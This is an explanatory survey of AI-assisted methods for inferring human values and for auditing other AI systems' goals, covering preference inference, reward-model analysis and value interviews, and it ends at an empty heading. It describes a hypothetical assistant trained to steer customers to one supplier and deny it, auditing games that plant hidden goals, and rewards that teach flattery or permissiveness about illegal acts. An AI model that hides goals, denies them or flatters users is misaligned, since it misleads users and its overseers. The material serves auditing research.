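# Using AI to study human goals and to interpret the goals of other AI systems

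## What the two tasks are and why AI is proposed for them

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people want. This depends on knowing what people want and what a given AI system is pursuing, both of which are hard to find out. Researchers now use AI systems to help with both tasks. Most of these systems are language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to produce text.

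To study human goals, a language model might interview a woman who has to decide whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home he once made her promise to avoid. It would ask what she fears, which outcome she would regret, and whether her answer would change if money were no concern. It would then write a short account of what she seems to care about, and she would correct it.

For the machine case, suppose a company runs a shopping assistant that somebody rewarded during training for steering customers to one supplier and for denying that it did so. Asking the assistant would not reveal this. An auditing agent, which is a language model equipped with tools, poses as several hundred customers, compares the recommendations, examines the assistant's internal workings and reports that the assistant favours the supplier. The assistant is the target model, the AI system whose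 goals are under study. If the woman objects that the interviewer has misunderstood her, her objection is useful evidence, but a denial from the target model is almost no evidence because its training would produce one whether or not the report was correct.

### Goals, values and preferences

A preference is a ranking of options, such as a care home over a live-in nurse. A stated preference is what a person says or a model outputs when describing its ranking, and a revealed preference is what their choices imply. The two often differ. A goal is an outcome that a person or system keeps acting to bring about even when the usual method is unavailable.

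"Value" is harder to define. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, use "human values" to mean roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. They mean the full set of detailed preferences rather than general aims such as happiness or loyalty. This definition depends heavily on reflection, and several of the proposals below disagree about how much reflection is allowed to change and who does the reflecting.

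When applied to a trained network, "goal" can mean at least three things. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to raise some score, and "goal" can mean whatever that score rewards. It can also mean a stable pattern in the network's choices, without any claim about what causes the pattern. This second use has a precedent in expected utility theory, the mathematics of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, pointed out on a mailing list that the original theory starts from decisions that obey certain consistency axioms and deduces from them what the agent wants. Finally, "goal" can mean an internal state that drives the network's choices, which an investigator could locate and change.

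The goal a network learns can differ from the goal its training score rewards. The shopping assistant's score rewarded sales by supplier A. If A was at the top of every list during training, the network may have learned to recommend whatever is listed first. Its choices in training would be the same whichever goal it had learned. More generally, behaviour alone is seldom enough to determine which goal produced it. If the assistant had learned to recommend the first item, an auditor who reported that it favours supplier A would be wrong about the network, even though the score did reward sales by A.

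An investigator looking for an internal state needs access to the network's internals. These include its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and its activations, which are the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output as it processes a text. Activations differ from one text to the next. White-box tools read or alter the internals. Black-box tools use only the inputs and outputs, which are usually all that a customer using a model over the internet can see.

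Reward models belong to both tasks. People mark the better of two answers, and a network learns to predict their choices. That network then scores another model's answers during training, far more of them than people could read. A reward model is therefore a crude model of what people want. Because the other model trains on its scores, a mistake about what people want carries over into that model's training.

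### Proposals from 2004 to 2026

The oldest and most ambitious proposal is from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He argued that people should build a superintelligent AI to work out what humankind would want if people knew more, had more capacity for thought, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better. The AI would extrapolate each person's volition from a detailed model of their mind.

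The extrapolation may have no definite result, contradict itself, or produce a result that the present Fred could not understand. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to weigh strength of conviction as well as numbers, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to steer it away from one. If the wishes proved too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down. Within two days, Yudkowsky had made the rules about agreement optional and stated in the essay that it was obsolete.

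People keep little control under this plan. The programmers choose the starting procedure, which the extrapolated wishes may then rewrite. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no, but Yudkowsky doubted whether the present should hold such a veto, because Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the year 2000 if they had been shown it. He accepts that between friends, a person's considered refusal settles the matter. He does not extend that rule to a superintelligence, because a genie that warns someone and then grants them a fatal wish has not helped them. The essay offers no method for the machine to tell a person's volition from its own mistake about that person. It describes the step that turns a brain state into a volition as "something complicated".

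The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing them out. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) attempts a precise version. It places a simulated copy of a human in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and defines the AI's goal as whatever the copy eventually decides on. People write the definition and supply the person to copy, and the AI reasons about the copy's deliberation, which need never take place.

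Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise specification that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, and even his narrower claim is open to doubt. An AI might be unable to reason about such a remote definition, and a person in such strange surroundings might reach conclusions that no actual person would endorse.

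Irving and Askell, who were then at OpenAI, turned from hypothetical people to real ones. They started from the scheme behind reward models, which is to ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better and train a model to generalize from the answers. But people sometimes judge badly because they have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, or the question takes more thought than anyone can give it. The wording matters too. "Do you prefer A or B?" may get a less accurate answer than the same question asked in the light of an argument.

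One remedy Irving and Askell discuss is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. A sound judge could follow arguments she would never have thought of, but a prejudiced judge would reward the debater who played on her prejudice. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above a certain threshold of ability and misleads those below it, though they say this is an intuition. They call for social scientists because where real people fall is an empirical question. The experiments could start at once, with people playing the AI systems.

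They also cite Sugden's remark that a human being is not a rational entity enclosed in an error-prone psychological shell, which bears on every proposal so far. If he is right, "what she would want without her errors" may have no single answer, because different ways of removing the errors would produce different people. They offer a modest fallback in which an AI that recognizes a disagreement or a gap in its knowledge can choose an action that is reasonable either way, hand the question back to people, or wait.

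OpenAI then proposed giving AI a much larger share of the work. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, described three stages: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. Researchers would move from producing research to reviewing it. The plan relies on the belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. The closest evidence is an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws in summaries, on average, when they had critical comments written by a model. But spotting flaws in a summary is very different from judging whether an alignment technique works. OpenAI itself listed more serious worries: an assistant's subtle biases could grow when it helps evaluate other models, and even the least capable model that is useful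 for alignment research might be dangerous.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, with a four-year deadline and 20% of the computing power the company had secured to that date. To validate the researcher's alignment, OpenAI intended to automate the search for problematic behaviour and problematic internals, which made the study of one model by another part of the company's research programme.

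People on research forums proposed treating such searches as a contest, called an auditing game. One party plants a flaw or a goal in a model. A second party, either a person or an AI, doesn't know what was planted and tries to find it with interpretability tools, which are used to work out what happens inside a network. People keep a record of what was planted so that they can score the search.

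*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) describes a process in which a subject expert supplies the judgement and an AI agent does all the work that requires knowledge of neural networks. For example, a doctor asks a diagnostic model why it advised against surgery. The agent turns the question into competing hypotheses about the model's internals. The patient's age may have lowered the recommendation directly, or it may have activated a more general representation of risk. The agent locates the components involved, tests them on cases that separate the hypotheses, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few, and reports the results in medical language. The doctor replies that age should count for less with this patient, and the agent edits the model's weights.

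Barez presents this as an agenda, not a finished system, and one step in his worked example looks weak. A doctor wants the model to ignore hair colour. The agent adjusts the model's weights until an "investigator" model, trained to answer questions about activations, answers no when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. The agent then verifies the repair by asking the investigator the same question on test cases. But the adjustment may change the investigator's answer without removing the influence. Comparing the model's advice for patients who differ only in hair colour would give stronger evidence, and Barez asks for tests on the model's output elsewhere in the agenda.

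### The shortage of human time

All these proposals respond to a shortage of human time. Fred would need years of education before he could say what an AI should do, and Christiano's simulated person has free time that living people lack. Irving and Askell note that people are slow and expensive compared with computers. OpenAI needed about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions.

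A model's internals are even harder to examine by hand. Barez reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from a single production model using sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many components, few of which are active at once. Examining one million features for five minutes each would take one person about forty working years, and the model would be out of use long before then.

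This is a good reason to want AI's help, but it is not evidence that the help is accurate. If people needed as long to check an AI's account as to produce their own, AI would save them no time. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether quick and reliable checks exist.

### Four checks on a claim about a goal

A claim about a goal should predict new choices. An account of the woman's values should predict what she says about a dilemma the interviewer never raised, and do so better than a guess from her age and background. An account of the shopping assistant should predict its recommendation for a product the auditor has not tried. In Barez's procedure, the agent stops testing a hypothesis about a component only when the hypothesis correctly predicts the component's behaviour across diverse inputs.

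The claim should also hold when the situation changes, because new cases can share the coincidence that misled the investigator. To test this, the investigator can move supplier A to the bottom of the list. If the recommendations then go to whichever supplier is listed first, the claim about A was false, even if it correctly predicted many earlier recommendations. When studying a person, the investigator can reword the question or ask it on another day.

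If the claim names an internal cause, altering that cause should change the behaviour in the way the claim implies. Barez imagines a neuron that responds to a patient aged 72. It might detect age, risk factors in general, or numbers above 50. Switching it off could well reduce the model's bias against older patients under more than one of these readings, but if the neuron detects risk, the model would also lose its legitimate risk assessment. The investigator therefore has to look at what else changes. Nobody can run this check on the woman in the same way. The closest equivalent is to change a belief, for example by opening the boxes in front of Fred and watching whether he switches to B.

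The remaining check is whether the method, rather than any single claim, can find goals that someone planted on purpose. OpenAI's 2023 announcement included a plan to train misaligned models deliberately and confirm that its techniques detect the worst kinds of misalignment. Barez proposes artificial set-ups in which the true mechanism is known. The test also needs models without planted goals, because a method that reports a hidden goal in every model would pass a test that used only models with planted ones. A good score is evidence that the method can find goals nobody planted only to the extent that those goals resemble the planted ones.

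## Inferring goals from choices and ratings

One way to find out what someone wants is to watch what they do and work out which goal would make it sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, a number for every action in every situation. A program then learns a policy, a rule for acting, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated the case of an agent that acts optimally. They meant the method for teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and for finding the reward that a natural system pursues.

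Suppose a delivery driver always takes the ring road instead of driving through town. A reward for saving time would explain this if the ring road is faster, but so would a reward for avoiding pedestrians or seeing the sea. Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and it always includes some useless ones. *Learning from humans*, an introduction in The Gradient, gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because none can collect more than another.

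The ambiguity does little harm if the aim is only to copy the driver. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The ambiguity matters more when conditions change. If roadworks slow the ring road, a driver who wants to save time will switch to the town route, but one who wants to see the sea will not. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still call the problem ill-posed for this reason, and propose a rule for choosing among the policies that the candidate rewards imply. Earlier, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combined prior knowledge with the observed actions to give each possible reward a probability. But if two rewards predict the same actions, observing those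 actions doesn't change their relative probability from the prior.

### What a noisy choice reveals

People do not act optimally, so most current methods allow for mistakes and treat costly mistakes as rarer than cheap ones. For a choice between A and B, the usual formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much better A is than B for the person choosing, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she tosses a coin, and if β is large she almost always picks what she prefers. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe it as the standard basis for training language models on human preferences.

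Suppose a woman picks fruit over cake at lunch on eight days out of ten. Then P is 0.8, exp(−βΔ) is 0.25, and βΔ is ln 4, or about 1.386. Her choices determine only this product. If β is 1, then Δ is 1.386, and she likes fruit a good deal more. If β is 10, then Δ is 0.139, and she likes fruit only slightly more but chooses very carefully. If β is −1, then Δ is −1.386, and she prefers cake but usually chooses what she likes less. Watching her for a year would give a better estimate of βΔ but would not show which of these three explanations is right.

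Suppose she also picks fruit over no dessert on nine days out of ten, so that βΔ for that pair is ln 9, or about 2.197. If β is the same for both pairs, the gap between fruit and nothing is about 1.6 times the gap between fruit and cake, whatever the value of β. An investigator can therefore recover the relative strength of one person's preferences, but not their direction, because the same choices also fit a negative β with every preference reversed. Comparing two people requires a further assumption. A colleague who picks fruit on six days out of ten may care less about the difference, or he may just choose less carefully.

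Fruit and cake also differ in sugar, price and distance from the till, and any of these could be the reason for her choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model represents each option by thousands of numbers and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

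### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the rule that simpler explanations are better does not rule out the seemingly absurd case of a woman who reliably chooses what she likes less. They divide behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases and errors. Even if an observer knows the person's policy perfectly, meaning what the person would do in every situation, for any reward there is some planner that would produce that policy.

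They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Suppose the woman's lunches turn out to follow a rule: cake on the two Fridays in a fortnight and fruit on the other eight working days. Then the following explanations are hardly longer than the rule itself:

- Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner follows the rule regardless.
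- Her reward is 1 for doing what the rule prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her reward is −1 for doing what the rule prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

No explanation can be much shorter than these. Any correct pair of planner and reward produces the rule in one easy step, so a program for the pair is already nearly a program for the rule. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer. For example, she might prefer fruit, allow herself a treat at the end of the week, and overestimate how much she will enjoy it. This explanation has to include the size of her error, which the rule alone does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would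 pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those buyers would have to separate preference from error in every price. Someone who chose the shortest program would therefore get one of the empty explanations.

Simplicity also cannot rule out the explanation in which the woman's preferences are reversed. That explanation reverses the sign of every reward in the reasonable explanation and uses a planner that treats each reward as its opposite. It produces identical behaviour, and its program is only a few symbols longer.

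The reversal follows directly from the definitions. The claim that reasonable explanations are longer is less certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture because nobody has formally defined "reasonable". Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language to make the true explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. It is hard to see how an investigator could exploit either gap without already knowing the answer.

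All these explanations predict the same choices in every situation, so testing their predictions cannot show which one is correct. But they have different implications for what would help her. An assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would bring her cake every day, and one that accepted the zero-reward explanation would have no reason to bring her anything.

### Assumptions, new situations and asking

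An obvious response is to make assumptions about human error. Few people would object to requiring β to be positive, which rules out the reversed fruit-eater. But the formula still treats mistakes as random, while many human mistakes are systematic. Someone who means to save but spends his whole salary every month will look like someone who does not want savings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with the preferences. This method can only correct for biases that somebody thought to include.

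Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because no amount of observation could establish them. They do not think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions of this kind, and a small set might be enough. But in one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

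Another reply is to watch the person in more varied situations. An observer who sees a perfectly rational agent act in enough different environments can determine its reward, apart from the scale and a constant. This fails for an agent of unknown rationality, because the argument holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. New situations are still useful in practice, because an observer always brings some assumptions to them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confidence that his cards are better. Her behaviour in a hand where she knew his cards would show which she wanted, provided she acts sensibly on what she knows.

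If Alice were a computer program, the observer could also read her code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Examining the internals of AI models might similarly show how they make choices, which is one reason to do it as well as giving them choice tests, though the same difficulty applies.

The remaining reply is to ask people what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, an answer is another action, and someone who reliably does the opposite of what she wants might also say the opposite of what she thinks. So asking helps only if people mostly know what they want and mostly say so. We shouldn't rely too heavily on this assumption, because people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. Still, the assumption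 is mild for simple subjects, such as what to have for lunch, and interviews can provide a second source of evidence on harder ones.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much asking people about their preferences adds to observing their choices. They had a language model write reasons for and against many options and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. They then matched each dimension to a direction in the numbers that represent the options. About 450 people each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and another 449 each made 20 choices between films. For participants who only made choices, a preference model restricted to the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The language model's dimensions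 were therefore a useful assumption about which differences matter to people.

After each choice, the other participants also saw three statements of what the model had inferred about them, which they could correct. One group could only keep or delete each statement. Another could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". On dilemmas, keeping or deleting statements raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points, and using the scale raised it by 2.3. On films, the scale added 2.6 points, but keeping or deleting had no distinguishable effect (−0.7 points).

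The people who kept or deleted statements about films clearly preferred the profile that used their edits to the one that ignored them, even though it predicted their choices no better. An interviewer should therefore test a description on new choices even when the subject says "yes, that's me". The corrections were most useful when the model had seen only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as it saw more.

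### Putting a body of ratings into words

Companies train reward models on people's ratings, but these models output only a score, with no explanation. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to describe which qualities get high ratings, ideally before anyone trains a model on those ratings.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress people's choices between answers into a list of principles. This reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write the list, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. In the inverse procedure, a language model sees a pair of answers and the one the person chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining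 principle to the whole dataset, and the researchers keep those that agree with the human choices more often than they disagree. To test the final list, they give it to a language model and count how often its choices match the people's.

Ordinary ratings make this a weak test, because language models' choices already reflect most common preferences and would match the ratings without a list. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the ratings in one human dataset, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. With a list drawn from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of new reversed choices, compared with 27% without a list. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists. The score therefore depends on the model as well as the list.

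Findeis and colleagues also applied the method to groups. People born in one region had ranked a particular model unusually high in an earlier study, and the lists suggested that they liked its short answers. This explanation rests on 30 pairs, and the researchers used the same pairs to write the lists and to test them. They warn that several lists may fit the same ratings equally well, that none of them shows what the raters had in mind, and that someone could pick the list that supports a prejudice.

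In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first identify how paired answers differ, without using the ratings. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one answer's numbers from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This gives 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another language model checks the description on new pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions do not match. They then use the ratings to estimate how much each remaining feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen, holding answer length constant.

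This order separates what a dataset could reveal from what the raters preferred. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, the ratings can't show whether people prefer secular or religious answers, however many people take part. A company can find this out before paying raters. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, the answers differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, which gave people the same instruction but asked one model for answers with diverse values, the answers differed more in content.

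Across seven datasets, the features achieved an average of 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with raters' written reasons, which the method had never used. According to a language-model judge, 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The agreement is above chance but modest, given how loosely the random features could match.

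The method revealed some preferences that a developer would want to know about. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and the winning answer often complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with little or no drop in its other scores. The correction was a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the researchers decided that these votes should not count as evidence of what the model ought to do.

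In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, probably because they were irrelevant and not because the raters were indifferent to the environment. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it. A correlation in the ratings can therefore help predict what a model will learn from them even when it is misleading about what the raters want.

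### Finding what a training run rewarded

After training, developers may also want to know what a reward has taught a model. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a tool for this called Obj-Disco. It needs the reward scores and several copies of the model saved during training, which it uses to search for a short list of plain-language objectives whose weighted sum approximates the reward.

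In an invented example, a company trains a support chatbot and saves copies along the way. A customer wants to cancel a phone contract, and the copies produce four kinds of reply. The average reward is 4, which is the best prediction before the tool has found any objective.

| Reply | Reward | Left after "gives more detail" | Left after adding "praises the customer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no praise | 1 | −1 | 0 |
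| Detailed, no praise | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Short, with praise | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| Detailed, with praise | 7 | +1 | 0 |

The tool first picks the prompts where its prediction is worst and shows a language model how the chatbot's replies to them changed during training. The language model proposes two objectives, "gives more detail" and "praises the customer", and a judge model scores every reply on both. Detail alone predicts a reward of 2 for short replies and 6 for detailed ones, which is wrong by 1 each time. Praise alone predicts 3 without praise and 5 with it, which is wrong by 2, so the tool selects detail.

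The tool then checks the chosen objective in two ways. First, a panel of language models scores the replies against the words "gives more detail", and these scores must be close to the ones the tool used. A vague objective such as "has the right tone" might fail this test because the panel interprets it differently. Second, the average score for detail must follow a regular curve over the saved copies, such as a rise that is steady or levels off. If the objective fails either test, the tool discards it and starts another round.

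Detail passes, so the tool subtracts the part of each reward that detail explains. The third column shows what is left, which is 1 point for replies with praise and -1 for replies without it. The tool repeats the search on these remainders, and praise explains them completely. The company now knows that the reward is 1 point, plus 4 for detail and 2 for praise, and that it has been training its chatbot to flatter customers. If every reply with praise had also been detailed, the tool could not have separated the two.

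Chen and colleagues test a list by training a fresh copy of the model on it. They score the new model's answers with the original reward and divide by the score of a model trained on the original reward. Obj-Disco's lists scored over 90% in every setting, both for rewards the researchers had built from three known objectives and for reward models published by others. Lists made by simply asking a language model sometimes scored nearly as high, but the results were less consistent.

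The 90% is an average over answers, not the share of objectives the tool found. The tool could miss an objective that matters in only a few conversations and still score almost as well. In one example, it found that a published reward model for helpfulness encouraged "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". A safety team would want to know about this objective more than any other, but its weight was only 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific and clear advice.

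Over 34 runs on this reward model, the tool reported a misaligned objective in 58.8%. Asking a language model for a list of objectives found none, and using a list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance found one in 44.1% of runs. If the tool's runs are independent, at least one of three would find a misaligned objective about 93% of the time, so an auditor should not stop after one. The auditor should also run the tool on a reward model known to be harmless, to learn how often the tool raises a false alarm.

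Chen and colleagues ran two studies with people, and the results were weaker than the 90% suggests. In one, participants saw replies that the tool had picked to illustrate an objective and had to identify that objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the replies were picked at random and 25% for guessing. In the other, participants saw a reply from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four replies from other models. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, more often than any other, and the model before training 20.6% of the time. The lists capture something that people can recognize, though in both studies participants chose a different option most of the time.

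Language models do most of the judging. They propose the objectives, score the replies and check the descriptions, and they decided which objectives counted as misaligned in the 34 runs. Even the rewards with known objectives were sums of language-model scores, which made them unusually easy for a language model to describe. Chen and colleagues name the judges' biases as a main limitation, along with the cost of computing. Using a panel of several models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but not of a bias they share. If every judge scores confident answers as accurate, whether or not they are, a reward for confidence will be listed as "improves accuracy", and the panel will approve it. People could catch this by checking the facts in a sample of replies and scoring those replies against each description themselves.

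## Interviewing one person about their values

Because choices alone leave a person's preferences ambiguous, an investigator may also have a language model interview her about them.

### The procedure

The investigator starts by choosing decisions that the interview should predict, because an aim such as "find out what this person values" provides no way to score the result. For a woman arranging care for her father, these might include choosing between a care home ten minutes away and a better one two hours away, or deciding whether to hire a live-in nurse who would use up most of her savings. The investigator writes perhaps twenty such cases before the interview and doesn't show them to the interviewer.

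The model then interviews her. It can ask open questions, such as what she would regret most, or pose edge cases, invented situations near the point where her answer might change. Suppose she says she could never break her promise to keep her father out of a care home. The model might ask whether she would still keep it if he no longer recognized his own house. Her answer would show whether she cares about the promise itself or about sparing him distress.

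Afterwards the model writes a value profile, a short account of what matters to her in these decisions and which things she would give up for others. Each claim should come with a quotation from her answers, so that she and the investigator can check it. She then corrects the profile. Her approval is not enough, as the edited film profiles in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment showed.

Finally, a model predicts her answers to the unseen cases from the profile, and she answers them herself. The investigator should compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy without any information about her, and with the accuracy of predicting the answer most other people give. If nearly everyone prefers the nearby home, a profile that correctly predicts her preference for it may contain nothing specific to her.

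### Five minutes on one subject

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested a short form of this procedure, which they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). They argue that people find it hard to specify a preference by writing instructions or labelling examples. If someone says she likes articles about tennis, for example, an interviewer can ask whether she follows the professional circuit or wants to improve her own serve.

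Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask questions in one of three styles. It asked yes-or-no questions ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"), open questions, such as what hobbies the person has and why they enjoy them, or edge-case questions, in which it made up examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. People could answer at any length. Li and colleagues had also tried free conversation, but GPT-4 tended to repeat itself or to follow up on the person's last remark and stray from the task.

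Participants in the experiment judged which of 16 online articles they would like to read, in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings looked like well-formed email addresses. The email task represents cases where an investigator wants to know what someone believes about a technical subject, for example before teaching it.

The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of subject and method. Each participant spent up to five minutes being interviewed or using an alternative method, and then judged the test cases. One alternative was to write a paragraph describing their preferences. For articles, two other alternatives were to label real articles that a program had picked at random or to label ones it had picked for variety. Li and colleagues registered the design and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select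 favourable results afterwards.

GPT-4 then read what each person had said or written and gave a probability that the person would answer yes to each test case. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. For example, if it gave yes a probability of 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. Li and colleagues measured how far this score rose above GPT-4's score without any information, and added up the rise over the five minutes. A method that raised the score early therefore did better than one that reached the same level later.

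Open-ended questions did better than every alternative on the tasks about articles and email addresses. On the task about stealing bread, they did better than no interview but only about as well as the paragraphs people wrote themselves. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less.

Part of the interviews' advantage was speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the scores at the end of the five minutes, the interviews still tended to lead, but the difference was not always statistically significant. When they used GPT-4o to make the predictions from the same transcripts, open questions still led on articles but fell behind on email addresses.

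### An hour on the whole person

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) gave the interviewer far more time but got a worse result. They had 46 adults type answers to ten open questions, each on a different subject, such as fears, coping with stress, conflicts between values and the meaning of their lives. The interviewer, a DeepSeek model, then asked three to five follow-up questions about anything that seemed unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or characteristic. It also wrote a summary of the person. The session took about an hour.

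The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, which Su and colleagues had adapted from psychology experiments and set in everyday scenes. Examples included dividing money fairly, choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and responding to a friend who keeps cancelling. Participants chose among three or four courses of action in seventeen of the dilemmas, gave a rating on a five-point scale in seven, and gave a ranking in one. Su and colleagues had GPT-5 predict each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

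| Basis for the prediction | Average score on the 25 dilemmas |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, told nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the full interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. All five methods did better, but mostly by predicting how people in general answer. Given the statistical uncertainty, the full interview could have raised GPT-5's score by up to about four points, but not by a large amount.

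Tailoring the questions to the person did not help either. Of the 46 participants, 26 also answered the same four questions. GPT-5 scored 40.2% with the tailored follow-ups and 39.4% when these four questions replaced them.

Su and colleagues then investigated why GPT-5 made wrong predictions even with the full interview. They had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different company, examine all 453 of these errors on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. They gave Claude the interview, the person's real answer and GPT-5's reasoning, and required it to support each claim about the interview with an exact quotation. In 85% of the errors, Claude found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. It found that GPT-5 had overlooked evidence in 3.8%, failed to combine passages in 4.4% and drawn the wrong conclusion from the right passage in 6.8%.

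An auditor who knows the right answer can easily find support for it in hindsight, so Su and colleagues also had Claude judge all 782 combinations of a person and a multiple-choice dilemma without seeing any answers or predictions. Claude found relevant evidence in the interview for 52% of them, but the person had said something explicit about that kind of situation in only nine combinations. Where Claude found evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the majority answer in the same cases.

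A second language model, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, repeated both audits and got largely the same results. No person checked either model's labels, so the 85% depends on how well language models identify relevant evidence.

The interviews did contain information about personality. Su and colleagues asked GPT-5 for two guesses at each person's Myers–Briggs type, which is one of 16 personality types. One of the guesses was right for 32.6% of people when GPT-5 was given only the answers to the ten main questions, and for 54.3% when it was also given the follow-ups. The follow-ups hardly improved its guesses about whether people were high or low on the Big Five personality traits (60.4% to 61.7%). Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". They treat the Myers–Briggs result only as supporting evidence, because people reported their own types and some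 gave two.

The participants may also have lacked a stable policy for an interview to find. The dilemmas included five pairs that posed the same trade-off, such as privacy against usefulness, in different settings, and people took the same side in both settings for only 33% of the pairs. Some of this switching may be reasonable, since the setting can matter. Su and colleagues asked each dilemma only once. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would show how well anyone could hope to predict their answers.

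### Why the short interview did better

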